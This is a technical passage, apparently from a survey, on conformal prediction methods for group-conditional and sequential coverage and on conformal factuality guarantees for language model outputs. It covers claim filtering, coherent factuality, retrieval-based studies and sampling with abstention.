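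The first real application predicted violent crime rates in US communities from their demographics, using 200 random splits into 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. The class contained a constant, the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents, and a flexible function of all the features with a penalty on its size. Conditional calibration reached the 90% coverage target both overall and when communities were weighted by any of the four percentages, while split conformal prediction reached it only overall. Coverage also improved among communities in the top half, top 30% and top 10% for each racial group, although these subsets were not in the class and so had no guarantee.

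In the second application, a neural network identifies which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell received from a microscope image. The images come from 51 experiments on four cell types, and small differences in laboratory conditions affect the network's accuracy. The network had been trained on 37 of the experiments, and the calibration and test images came from the other 14. New images are not labeled by experiment, so Gibbs and colleagues trained a classifier on separate images to estimate the probability of each experiment and used these probabilities as the function class. Split conformal coverage varied widely across experiments and cell types, while conditional calibration was close to 90% on all of them. This result is empirical, since the group guarantee applies when the class contains the group indicators, and here it contained estimated membership probabilities.

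### Populations with a different mix of inputs

A non-negative weight $f$ can also describe a change in the population, where new inputs arrive with frequencies proportional to $f(x)$ times their old frequencies and the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Conditional calibration has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ after any such change with $f$ in its class, and the user doesn't need to know in advance which $f$ will apply.

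If the number of medical questions doubles, for instance, the weight is 2 on medical questions and 1 on the rest. This is the sum of the indicators of "everyone" and M, so coverage stays at 90%. Doubling only the medical questions asked in Spanish gives a weight outside the class. With plenty of data, the thresholds match BatchGCP's, which cover only 82.5% of those questions, so overall coverage would fall to 88.75%.

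Richer classes can include weights concentrated around any chosen input, as the flexible function in the crime study does. The penalty that keeps such a fit stable also pushes coverage away from the target, but Gibbs and colleagues show how to use the fit to estimate this deviation. In the crime data, estimated coverage was low in communities with older residents and high in those with high incomes. At two communities they examined closely, the estimates matched the coverage on test data.

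### Averaged over calibration samples, or for the sample in hand

The finite-sample bound averages over both the new case and the calibration data. Coverage could average 90% by being 95% for half of the possible calibration samples and 85% for the other half. A company that calibrates a model once and then uses it for a year has only one calibration sample, so it would prefer a guarantee that coverage is close to 90% for that sample with high probability. The word "conditional" may refer here to the calibration sample or, as in conditional calibration, to the new input.

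When a group is small, the coverage from a particular calibration sample can differ substantially from the average. In a disjoint group with 20 calibration examples, Mondrian conformal prediction has average coverage of 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points across calibration samples.

The table compares the guarantees for a listed group $g$ with share $p$. For Mondrian prediction, $n_g$ is the number of calibration examples in the group.

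| Method | Coverage minus target, averaged over samples | Coverage minus target for the sample in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mondrian (disjoint groups) | Between 0 and $1/(n_g+1)$ | Shortfall of order $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ |
| BatchGCP | Order $\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert/n}\,/\,p$, in either direction | Same order |
| Conditional calibration | Between 0 and $\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert/((n+1)p)$; exactly 0 if randomised | No bound from Gibbs and colleagues |

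Bairaktari and colleagues improved BatchGCP's original fourth-root bound to a square root, the best possible rate, but the constants are still large. With three groups, 1,000 examples, a group share of 40% and 95% confidence, their bound allows a coverage gap of more than 21 percentage points, compared with 0.75 points for conditional calibration's average guarantee. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, conditional calibration's coverage stayed close to the target from sample to sample, so the lack of a theorem guaranteeing this may matter little when groups are reasonably large.

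Extra information about the population can reduce how much coverage varies between samples. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information*, reweight the calibration examples to match known facts, such as the true share of a group. This helps when coverage under a single threshold differs between the group and everyone else. In the example with 1,000 questions, a single threshold covers 76.9% of medical questions and 98.7% of the others. Knowing the exact share of medical questions would cut the variance of overall coverage by about 13% in large samples. The drawback is that average coverage may now fall below the target by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which split conformal prediction rules out. Wang and colleagues extend the reweighting to lists of groups and again prove a bound for the sample in hand.

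*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) applies high-probability guarantees to individual inputs by bounding how often a randomly drawn input has low coverage. The average error rate alone gives a crude bound of this kind. If it is 10%, at most a fifth of inputs can have an error rate above 50%.

### Groups that depend on the answer

Conditional calibration and BatchGCP require groups that depend only on the input. Mondrian prediction allows groups that depend on the true answer, such as "toxic comments that mention religion", but its groups can't overlap. Kandinsky conformal prediction, by Bairaktari and colleagues, allows groups that overlap and depend on the true answer. Like BatchGCP, it fits one quantile regression to the calibration data, but its threshold $t(x,y)$ may depend on the candidate answer, as in Mondrian prediction.

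If group membership is not recorded, as may happen with a user's age group, the regression can use the estimated probability of each group instead of a 0-or-1 indicator. The guarantee then holds for the real groups, provided that the probabilities are correct and account for all the information the score depends on. A second version of the method includes the test case in the fit. This gives an average bound of the same form as conditional calibration's, but requires new regressions for every test case.

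Bairaktari and colleagues tested the first version on income prediction in up to 31 US states, with 4,000 calibration examples per state and the state hidden at test time. Its average coverage gap across states was smaller than that of split conformal prediction or the largest-threshold method, and stayed stable as they added states. The difference in coverage between the best- and worst-covered states grew for every method but was smallest for Kandinsky.

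A second test used online comments in 16 overlapping groups, defined by eight demographic attributes and whether the comment was toxic. With an average of 250 calibration examples per group, a separate threshold for each label did best. Kandinsky had the smallest average gap once groups averaged more than 500 examples, and unlike the per-label thresholds, it kept improving with more data. The experiments did not include conditional calibration.

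### Where the remaining error comes from

Exact coverage in listed groups can coexist with large errors at individual inputs. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* splits the gap between actual and target coverage into three parts:

- error in learning the score, including any part of it estimated from the calibration data
- error in estimating a threshold from a finite sample
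- mismatch between the threshold that the method aims for and the one that the input or group needs

More data reduces the first two but not the third. With one threshold for all 1,000 questions, coverage for medical questions in Spanish is 0.577 instead of the required 0.9, however many calibration examples there are.

When BatchGCP is judged on its listed groups, the mismatch is zero and the total error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The estimation error of conditional calibration, averaged over individual inputs, shrinks only as $1/n^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms, so making it ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as much data. A further error remains if no function in the class matches the true thresholds. The same paper uses the mismatch to choose the score whose coverage varies least with the input, and shows how to do this without losing marginal coverage.

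Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, minimise the remaining coverage error directly. Their method, MOPI, chooses the sets $C$ that make the worst weighted error as small as possible:

$$\min_C \max_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[f(Z)\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y \notin C(X)\} - \alpha) - f(Z)^2\big],$$

where $Z$ is whatever coverage should not depend on, such as a list of group memberships. Suppose the error rate exceeds $\alpha$ by $a$ at some value of $Z$. The inner problem there is to maximise $fa - f^2$, which gives $f = a/2$ and a value of $a^2/4$. If $f$ can take any value at each $Z$, the maximum is therefore a quarter of the mean squared coverage error, and minimising one minimises the other.

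With overlapping groups, each value of $Z$ corresponds to a cell, so MOPI targets coverage in cells that nobody listed. In the four-cell example, the large-sample thresholds of conditional calibration leave a typical gap of 6.3 percentage points between cell coverage and the target, which MOPI could reduce to zero. But $K$ overlapping groups can create up to $2^K$ cells, and Bao and colleagues' bound for each group's coverage grows with the square root of the number of cells. MOPI therefore has the same data problem as setting a separate threshold for each cell.

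MOPI needs $Z$ only during calibration, so it can also aim for equal coverage across a sensitive attribute that is unavailable at test time, although an error remains if the attribute affects the required sets and cannot be inferred from the input. When the answer consists of several numbers, MOPI can change the shape of the prediction set as well as its size. Bao and colleagues report smaller sets than existing methods, with reliable conditional coverage, on simulated and real data. Unlike conditional calibration, MOPI has no exact finite-sample guarantee, and in practice it replaces the yes-or-no indicator of a miss with a smooth approximation so that standard optimisers can solve the problem.

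## Sequential multivalid prediction: coverage when cases arrive one at a time

The methods so far need calibration data that resemble the cases to come. A deployed system may not have such data, because its users and their questions change over time. Sequential methods, also called online methods, drop this requirement and learn from each outcome as it arrives. Every round has three steps:

1. A case arrives, and the system sees its input and the groups it belongs to.
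2. The system chooses a threshold and issues a prediction set.
3. The system learns the true answer.

The guarantees hold for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm and everything that happened in earlier rounds. Without a fixed population, there is no underlying probability of coverage to speak of. Coverage instead means a frequency over the record so far. If $s_i$ is the true answer's score in round $i$, $t_i$ is the threshold, and $T_g$ is the number of rounds so far in group $g$, then coverage in that group is

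$$\frac{1}{T_g}\sum_{i:\,x_i \in g} \mathbf{1}\{s_i \le t_i\}.$$

Sequential multivalid prediction suits a system that keeps a running record of its successes in each domain, such as an assistant that later receives feedback on which of its medical answers were right.

### One argument for probabilities and intervals

A forecaster can achieve ordinary calibration even against an opponent by choosing each forecast partly at random, as long as the opponent has to commit to an outcome before seeing the draw. Otherwise, the opponent could make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and every forecast would be off by at least 50 points.

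Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, turn this idea into a single framework for multicalibration and multivalid intervals. For multicalibration, they divide the possible forecasts into $m$ buckets and keep a running error $V_{g,b}$ for each group $g$ and bucket $b$. This is the sum of outcome minus forecast over the rounds in that group and bucket. They then combine all the errors into one loss,

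$$L = \sum_{g,b} \big(e^{\eta V_{g,b}} + e^{-\eta V_{g,b}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant. The largest errors dominate this sum, so keeping $L$ small keeps every error small.

If the opponent had to reveal the true chance of the event first, the forecaster could state that chance, and $L$ would barely grow on average. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter in a zero-sum game when the players can randomise, so some random forecast limits the growth of $L$ just as well without the revelation. Gupta and colleagues show how to compute this forecast, which never needs to mix more than two values.

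With $k$ groups, the expected calibration gap in a combination of group and bucket that holds a share $p$ of the $T$ rounds is at most about

$$\frac{2}{p}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2km)}{T}}.$$

For 20 groups, ten buckets and a million rounds, this is 7 percentage points for a group and bucket combination that contains 10% of the rounds. The algorithm also lowers the known data requirements for ordinary multicalibration on a fixed dataset. It passes through the data only once, so it never checks a correction on data it has already used, but the resulting predictor is randomised.

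The same argument works for intervals, with coverage in place of the outcome. But an interval has two endpoints, and finding the right random choice requires solving a very large linear program in every round. Gupta and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it was not practical.

### A practical algorithm

In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) avoid the linear program by adjusting a single threshold on a nonconformity score. Their algorithm, MVP (multivalid predictor), divides the thresholds between 0 and 1 into $m$ buckets. For each group and bucket, it stores the number of rounds $n_{g,b}$ and the excess coverage $V_{g,b}$, the number of covered answers minus the number required by the target $q$. MVP handles each new input $x$ as follows.

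1. For each bucket $b$, add up the excess coverage over the groups that contain $x$, giving large errors extra weight:

$$C_b = \sum_{g:\,x \in g} \frac{e^{\eta V_{g,b}/f(n_{g,b})} - e^{-\eta V_{g,b}/f(n_{g,b})}}{f(n_{g,b})},$$

   where $f(n)$ grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$. A positive $C_b$ means that past thresholds in this bucket covered too often for groups like these.

2. If every $C_b$ is positive, use a threshold of 0. If every $C_b$ is negative, use 1.
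3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring buckets whose values have opposite signs, or where one value is zero. Choose at random between the boundary of the two buckets and a point just below it, with probabilities that make the average of the two $C$ values zero.
4. Issue the prediction set, observe the true answer, and update the counts for every group that contains $x$.

Suppose $C_b$ is −3 for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.6 and +1 for those from 0.6 to 0.7. MVP uses a threshold just below 0.6 with probability 1/4 and exactly 0.6 with probability 3/4, since $\tfrac14(-3) + \tfrac34(1) = 0$. The results for the two thresholds are recorded in different buckets, but unless the true score falls in the tiny gap between them, both thresholds cover the true answer or both miss it. The expected effect on the errors therefore cancels, whatever the opponent does.

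For each group and threshold bucket, the expected gap between coverage and target is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithms, where $n$ is the number of rounds in that combination. No method can improve on this rate, because even perfect thresholds leave chance fluctuations of that size. As with BatchMVP, scores must not bunch together, which adding a little random noise can ensure. But the constant is large. With 20 groups and 40 buckets, it exceeds 146, so the bound is uninformative for any combination with fewer than 20,000 rounds. Bastani and colleagues believe the large constant comes from their analysis rather than the algorithm.

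Their experiments support that view. One used 5,283 trading days of a stock's price history, with the day's volatility as the outcome and a coverage target of 90%. The 20 overlapping groups were all days, every second day, every third day, and so on up to every twentieth day. The researchers added noise to the returns for each group the day belonged to. They compared MVP with adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. ACI keeps a single threshold, raising it after each miss and lowering it slightly after each success. Its coverage was very close to 90% over all days but fell short in most of the other groups, by as much as 10 to 20 points. MVP's coverage was close to 90% in all 20 groups.

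When the data are well behaved, MVP's prediction sets are only slightly larger than those of a conformal method designed to produce small sets. On 30,000 ImageNet images, MVP's sets contained 2.14 labels on average, compared with 2.05 for the other method. MVP also needs no separate calibration data, so the underlying model can train on every past case.

### The full-or-empty trick

A forecaster can also use Roth's useless method on a sequence. Issuing the full set in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth gives 90% coverage, whatever an opponent does. Requiring the target coverage at each threshold value again rules this method out.

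ACI can reach its coverage target with intervals much wider than necessary. Bastani and colleagues ran ACI and MVP on scores that rose in equal steps from 0 to 0.5, so that each score was higher than all the earlier ones. Split conformal prediction would have covered none of them. ACI reached its target, but it did so mostly by using the maximum threshold of 1, and its threshold occasionally fell below the current score. If each interval extends one threshold on either side of a prediction, the average width was 1.839 for ACI and 0.526 for MVP. An average width of 0.5 would have been enough to cover every case.

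### What follows from low regret

Each ACI update is a small step that reduces the pinball loss. Algorithms of this kind usually guarantee low regret, meaning that their total loss is not much higher than that of the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. Minimising pinball loss on a fixed dataset gives the right coverage, which suggests that low regret might do the same for a sequence.

Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that low regret does not guarantee coverage. In their example, the target coverage is 50%, the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. The pinball loss is 0.05 per round, compared with 0.125 for the best fixed threshold, so regret is negative even though every prediction set misses the true answer.

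Low regret implies overall coverage when the cases are independent draws from one population and the threshold ignores the input. If the threshold depends on the input, low regret no longer implies overall coverage, even for independent draws. Two equally common kinds of question, with scores of 0.5 and 1, recreate the example. Low regret within every listed group therefore does not guarantee coverage in any of them.

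A stronger property, low swap regret, is enough. Swap regret is the loss the algorithm could have avoided by replacing each threshold value with the best alternative for that value. In the example, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 would remove all the loss, so swap regret is high. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage at each threshold value, and that low swap regret within each listed group is equivalent to multivalid coverage for those groups. Both results require scores without tight clusters or wide gaps. In BatchMVP's terms, swap regret within a group is the pinball loss that patches to that group could still remove.

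Ramalingam and colleagues also extend ACI to overlapping groups. Their algorithm, GCACI (group-conditional ACI), sets the threshold to a sum of one number $\lambda_g$ per group, as BatchGCP does. After a miss, it raises the number of every group that the case belongs to by $\eta q$, where $\eta$ is a step size. After a success, it lowers those numbers by $\eta(1-q)$. All the numbers start at zero, so after $T_g$ rounds in group $g$,

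$$\lambda_g = \eta\,T_g\,\big(q - \text{coverage in } g\big).$$

The coverage gap is therefore exactly $|\lambda_g|/(\eta T_g)$, and vanishes if $\lambda_g$ grows more slowly than $T_g$. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that $|\lambda_g|$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. In their experiments on stock, aerofoil and census data, it stayed below a small constant. GCACI also reached the target much faster than MVP, which did not fully converge for some of the smaller groups.

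That comparison is about coverage within groups, and GCACI does not guarantee coverage at each threshold. Convergence was generally fastest with a step size of 1, which is very large for scores between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one group, the target is 90% and every score is 0.25. With a step size of 1, the threshold falls from 1.1 to 0.2 in steps of 0.1, misses once at 0.2, and jumps back to 1.1. Coverage is exactly 90%, but most of the sets are far looser than necessary. A smaller step size makes the thresholds steadier but slower to respond to change.

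### Replacing the step size with bets

No step size is right for every sequence, and past data can't show which one will suit the future. In *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026), Bharti, Pal and colleagues remove the choice. Their algorithm, POGO, also uses one number per group but sets each number by a betting game. Each of the $k$ groups starts with wealth $1/k$. If $r$ is the group's miss rate so far, counting half an extra miss and one extra round, its number is the fraction

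$$\frac{r-(1-q)}{q(1-q)}$$

of its current wealth. A group with 15 misses in 99 rounds has $r = 0.155$, so at a 90% target its number is 61% of its wealth. Another miss would multiply that wealth by 1.55, and a success would multiply it by 0.94. Wealth, and with it the threshold, therefore rises quickly when misses are too frequent. When misses are too rare, the number is negative and tightens the sets.

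The proof compares two rates of growth. All groups together can gain at most $q$ times the true score in a round, because only a miss with a positive threshold pays out, and then the threshold is below the score. With scores between 0 and 1, total wealth therefore grows at most linearly. But a lasting coverage gap in any group would make that group's wealth grow exponentially, so no such gap can persist. After $T$ rounds, the gap in group $g$ is at most

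$$\frac{U+\sqrt{2\,T_g\,q(1-q)\,U}}{T_g}, \qquad U = \ln\big(1+q(T+1)\big)+\tfrac12\ln\big(\pi(T+1)\big)+\ln k.$$

With 50 groups, 50,000 rounds and a 90% target, this bound is 4.7 percentage points for a group with 5% of the cases. The corresponding bound for GCACI with a step size of 1 is 58 percentage points.

Bharti and colleagues tested POGO on simulated data of this size, with targets from 90% to 99%. Two of the 50 groups were rare, and their scores drifted over time. POGO and all but one of the GCACI variants had coverage within 3 points of the target in their worst groups, and POGO had the narrowest intervals. A method that guarantees only overall coverage reached at most 70% in some groups. When the scores of one rare group jumped a third of the way through, some variants that had done well until then had long runs of misses, while POGO's runs stayed short.

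POGO did less well on real data. When it was used to predict lengths of stay in intensive care and daily stock prices, its worst-group coverage was 1 to 2 percentage points below target, and its intervals were slightly narrower than those of the other methods. Some GCACI variants with small steps were equally good on these data, although nobody could have identified them in advance. POGO also controls coverage only by group, so a user who wants protection against the full-or-empty trick still needs a method such as MVP.

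### Missing labels and the next case

All these algorithms depend on learning the true answer. Users of a language model often don't report whether an answer was right, and those who do may report mostly errors. The guarantee then covers only the reported cases, which may differ from the rest. A new domain also has almost no protection at first. In the 50-group setting above, for example, POGO's bound is still 40 percentage points for a group with 100 labelled cases.

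Coverage over a whole sequence of past cases does not guarantee coverage on the next one. If 900 prediction sets contain the true outcome and the following 100 miss it, coverage is exactly 90%, but a user who arrives at the end of that sequence has little reason to trust the next set. Split conformal prediction does give a coverage probability for the next case, but it assumes exchangeability. Sequential methods avoid that assumption, so using their past coverage to predict coverage on the next case requires some other reason to think that it will resemble the earlier ones.

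## Conformal factuality: removing claims until the rest are probably all true

A system can build a prediction set for a four-option question by scoring every option, but it can't score every paragraph that might answer "Tell me about Abraham Lincoln", and a set of thousands of acceptable paragraphs would be useless to a reader. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduces conformal factuality, a method that returns a single answer and makes it less specific until it is probably true. The method splits a model's answer into separate claims and deletes the least certain ones. It uses calibration data to decide how strict the deletion must be so that the remaining claims are all true with a chosen probability, such as 80%.

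### Why a vaguer text is a larger prediction set

Every text has a set of statements that imply it. The set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes both "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" and "Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky". The set for "Lincoln was born in the United States" is larger, because it also includes statements that he was born in Ohio or Maine. A text that makes no claims follows from anything, so its set contains every statement.

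Let $E(y)$ be the set of statements that imply the text $y$, and let $y^*$ be a reference that settles what is true, such as an encyclopedia article. The text is true according to the reference exactly when $y^*$ implies $y$, that is, when $y^* \in E(y)$. This is the usual coverage condition, with $E(y)$ as the prediction set. Deleting claims enlarges $E(y)$, just as raising the threshold enlarges an ordinary prediction set. The system never has to list the contents of $E(y)$.

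### The method on five claims

1. A language model splits the answer into small claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. In the version that worked best, the model writes five more answers to the same prompt, and the score counts how many of them support the claim.
3. For each of $n$ calibration texts, someone labels every claim true or false. The text's safe threshold is the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims, which is the highest score of any false claim.
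4. Sort the safe thresholds and take the $k$-th smallest as $\hat q$, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new prompt, keep the claims that score above $\hat q$ and have a language model merge them into prose.

Suppose one of the calibration texts makes five claims about Lincoln.

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He was the 16th US president | 0.98 | True |
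| He was born in Kentucky | 0.90 | True |
| He studied law at Harvard | 0.70 | False |
| He had four sons | 0.60 | True |
| He died in 1866 | 0.30 | False |

The safe threshold is 0.70. A lower threshold would keep the claim about Harvard. A threshold of 0.70 removes both false claims, but also the true claim about his sons.

With 50 calibration texts and an 80% target, $k$ is 41. If the 41st smallest safe threshold is 0.75, a new text with the same five scores keeps its first two claims. If it is 0.65, the text also keeps the third, and the output counts as a failure even though two of its three claims are true.

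The safe threshold does the work of a nonconformity score, since it is high when the model was confident about something false. All the claims that remain in a new text are true exactly when the text's own safe threshold is at most $\hat q$. By the rank argument for split conformal prediction,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper bound assumes that no two safe thresholds tie, so it can fail if many texts contain no false claims. Both bounds assume that the merging step neither adds nor drops a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims beside the prose so that users can check this.

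They tested the method on GPT-4 around the start of 2024, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves. Between 25% and 30% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed about half of the claims. The share of answers without false claims rose by about 15 percentage points both for questions from Google searches, where filtering removed a quarter of the claims, and for competition mathematics, where it removed a tenth. GPT-4's error rates have little bearing on current models. How many claims have to be removed depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, which has remained a problem in later experiments.

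### What the guarantee covers

The 80% guarantee applies to the share of outputs that contain no false claims, averaged over prompts and calibration samples. With only 25 calibration texts per split, the actual share had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits.

Conformal factuality limits the probability that an output contains any false claim. It doesn't give the probability that a particular claim is true. A claim that barely clears the threshold is usually less likely to be true than one near the top, but the user sees no difference between them. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for image descriptions, instead limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. A 10% limit of that kind would allow one false claim in every ten-claim output, but all those outputs would count as failures under conformal factuality.

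The guarantee also doesn't cover completeness. An empty output counts as true, so the full-or-empty trick works here too. Even if a filter doesn't use this trick, empty outputs raise its overall rate. If half of all outputs are empty and 80% of all outputs contain no false claims, only 60% of the non-empty outputs contain no false claims.

This guarantee is marginal, so it does not extend to a particular domain or user, as Mohri and Hashimoto warn. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives a group-conditional version that calibrates disjoint groups separately, in the Mondrian style. The biography experiment in the next section deals with overlapping groups.

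### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rate differs between subjects and tried to even it out without a list of groups. They generated 300 texts in each of eight categories, such as cities and films, and had GPT-4o label the claims.

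Their method scores claims by uncertainty, so lower is better. They use part of the data to train a small neural network that predicts, from a numerical representation of the prompt, how much uncertainty can be allowed before false claims are likely to be kept. The system divides each claim's uncertainty by this prediction and applies a single conformal threshold to the ratios. The network's training data is separate from the data used to set the threshold, so the average guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly.

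The table shows some of the results for Gemma 3 12B, an open model, with an 80% target.

| Category | Outputs with no false claims, one threshold | Adapted to prompt | One threshold per category | Claims removed, one threshold | Adapted to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 88.6% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
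| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 85.1% | 80.6% |

The adaptive method cut the average distance from the target across all eight categories from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9. Separate thresholds cut it to 0.5, but they work only if each prompt's category is known. They are the simpler choice with hundreds of examples in each of eight disjoint categories. The adaptive method is more useful when nobody has labelled the categories, although it gives no guarantee for any of them and its results varied more from split to split.

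Adapting the threshold changed which claims were deleted but did not reduce the number much. Both versions removed about 81% of the true claims and left fewer than five claims per text on average, probably because the scores were poor at picking out false claims. On a standard measure of this ability, where 1 is perfect, the best of six scoring methods reached 0.238 for Gemma, compared with 0.138 for random scores.

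### Claims that depend on earlier claims

Deleting claims works reasonably well for biographies, where most sentences can stand alone. In a mathematical solution, it may remove the equation that the next line refers to. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the filter deletes the second of two expressions for a slope but keeps the line that begins "Setting these equal gives". Each remaining step passes when judged alone, but the argument no longer makes sense.

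Coherent factuality requires every claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o first draws a graph showing which claims each claim relies on. At each possible threshold, the filter drops the risky claims and any claims that rely on them. If step 3 relies on step 2 and the filter drops step 2, it also drops step 3, however confident the model is about step 3. Calibration proceeds as before, except that a text's safe threshold is now the point where its filtered version first stops being coherent and true.

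On GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems, this method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping about 80% of the claims. The original filter missed its targets when judged by this stricter standard. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter.

A coherent fragment is also a better starting point for a second attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT the filtered solutions and asked it to fill in the gaps. At a 95% target, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% with coherent fragments, but only to 26% with fragments from the original filter. At a 90% target, the rates were 10.9% and 16.6%. The completed solutions contain new claims, so the conformal guarantee no longer applies to them.

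*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to true logical dependencies, which may not be available in practice. This is only partly right, because if people judge the filtered solutions directly, the guarantee holds with any graph, and a bad graph only causes needless deletions. But Rubin-Toles and colleagues also use a labelling scheme that takes less work, which judges each claim on the assumption that the claims it relies on are true. Under this scheme, a missing link in the graph can produce a wrong label and break the guarantee. On MATH, thresholds from these labels held up against full human judgements, but GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long solutions. Its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and sometimes circular.

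### Empty and insufficient answers

Retrieval might reduce how much is lost by deleting claims, since a model given the right document should make fewer false ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, studied filtering in systems that use retrieval. They used 601 biographies with their Wikipedia pages, about 1,000 MATH problems with background notes, and 1,000 Google search questions with passages containing the answer. They tested thirteen open models from four families, ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. The models always received the right reference text, so the results don't reflect retrieval failures.

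Because an empty output counts as true, the study adds four measures to the usual factuality rate:

- the non-empty rate, which is the share of outputs with at least one claim left
- factuality among the non-empty outputs only
- sufficient correctness, the share of outputs that contain enough correct information to answer the question
- conditional sufficient correctness, the same share among answers that were sufficient before filtering

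The reference texts improved the unfiltered answers in every model family. On biographies of little-known people, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when all three had the reference texts. Filtering can't produce this improvement because it only removes claims. As the factuality target rose, more outputs became empty, and at high targets every scoring method discarded most of the true claims. At a 95% target, sufficient correctness was lower than conditional sufficient correctness, especially for mathematics and search questions, so some of the insufficient outputs were already insufficient before filtering.

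Larger scoring models did not reliably help. At the 95% target, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, preserved sufficient answers as well as the one with 32 billion. On biographies, a small model trained to check whether a document supports a statement matched or beat the language models' own confidence scores. By the study's estimates, it needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b for the same amount of text. On MATH, the language models' scores kept more true claims. This may be because MATH solutions contain steps that the background notes don't state.

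### Sampling a better answer instead of deleting

A filter can only work with the one answer the model wrote. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) look for a better answer among several. For each prompt, the model writes 20 responses. A second model scores each claim in a response from 0 to 1, and the response's score is the product of its claim scores. Ten claims at 0.95 each give about 0.60, so a long response scores well only if its claims score very close to 1. The system discards responses that score below a threshold $\tau$ and picks one of the rest at random, or abstains.

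Abstention has a fixed weight, 0.1 in the main experiments, and the 20 responses share the other 0.9 equally. Suppose four responses survive and one contains a false claim. Each has weight 0.045, and the total weight including abstention is 0.28. The system then gives an entirely true response with probability 48%, gives a partly false one with probability 16%, and abstains with probability 36%. If no response survives, it always abstains.

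The threshold comes from conformal risk control, introduced earlier with Mondrian prediction. Write $H_i(\tau)$ for the probability of a response with a false claim on calibration prompt $i$, which was 16% in the example. A stricter threshold can increase this probability. If it removed one of the three true responses, the 16% would become 19%. The method therefore uses $\bar H_i(\tau)$, the highest value of $H_i$ at $\tau$ or any stricter threshold, and picks the smallest $\tau$ for which

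$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n \bar H_i(\tau) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

This keeps the overall rate of responses with a false claim at or below $\alpha$, again averaged over prompts and calibration samples, with abstentions counted as true. The guarantee is exact when the response is chosen from the 20 sampled ones, but for draws from the model's full distribution it holds only as the number of samples grows.

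Emmenegger and colleagues compared this sampling method with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on responses from Llama 3.3 70B. Both methods met their targets. On MATH, the filter produced incomplete solutions at very high rates once the target reached 60%. Sampling degraded much less, and when it didn't abstain, the share of complete solutions rose with the target. On biographies, a language model judge rated the sampled responses as more complete and helpful than the filtered ones. But when abstentions were included in the average, the filter scored higher, because the judge rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal.

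Sampling thus concentrates the losses on prompts the model handles badly, whereas the filter spreads them over most prompts. It costs 20 responses per prompt, and on biographies a response that wasn't an abstention was slightly less likely to be entirely true than a non-empty filtered one. For a solution that is useful only when complete, this is clearly the better trade. For a biography, the choice depends on whether the reader would rather have three safe facts or an honest "I don't know". (When the answer is a single short claim, deleting it and abstaining amount to the same thing, and the choice becomes a decision about whether to defer.)

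### Changed models and distractors

All these guarantees assume that calibration texts and new texts are exchangeable. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't by filtering the answers of three small open models, once with calibration data from the same model and once with Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-labelled GPT-4 data. With the GPT-4 data, factuality often fell below the target, and for Qwen3-4B the drop was largest on MATH. Some document-checking scores still kept factuality at the target for that model, but only by discarding most of the true claims, and they did worse with Llama 3.2 3B.

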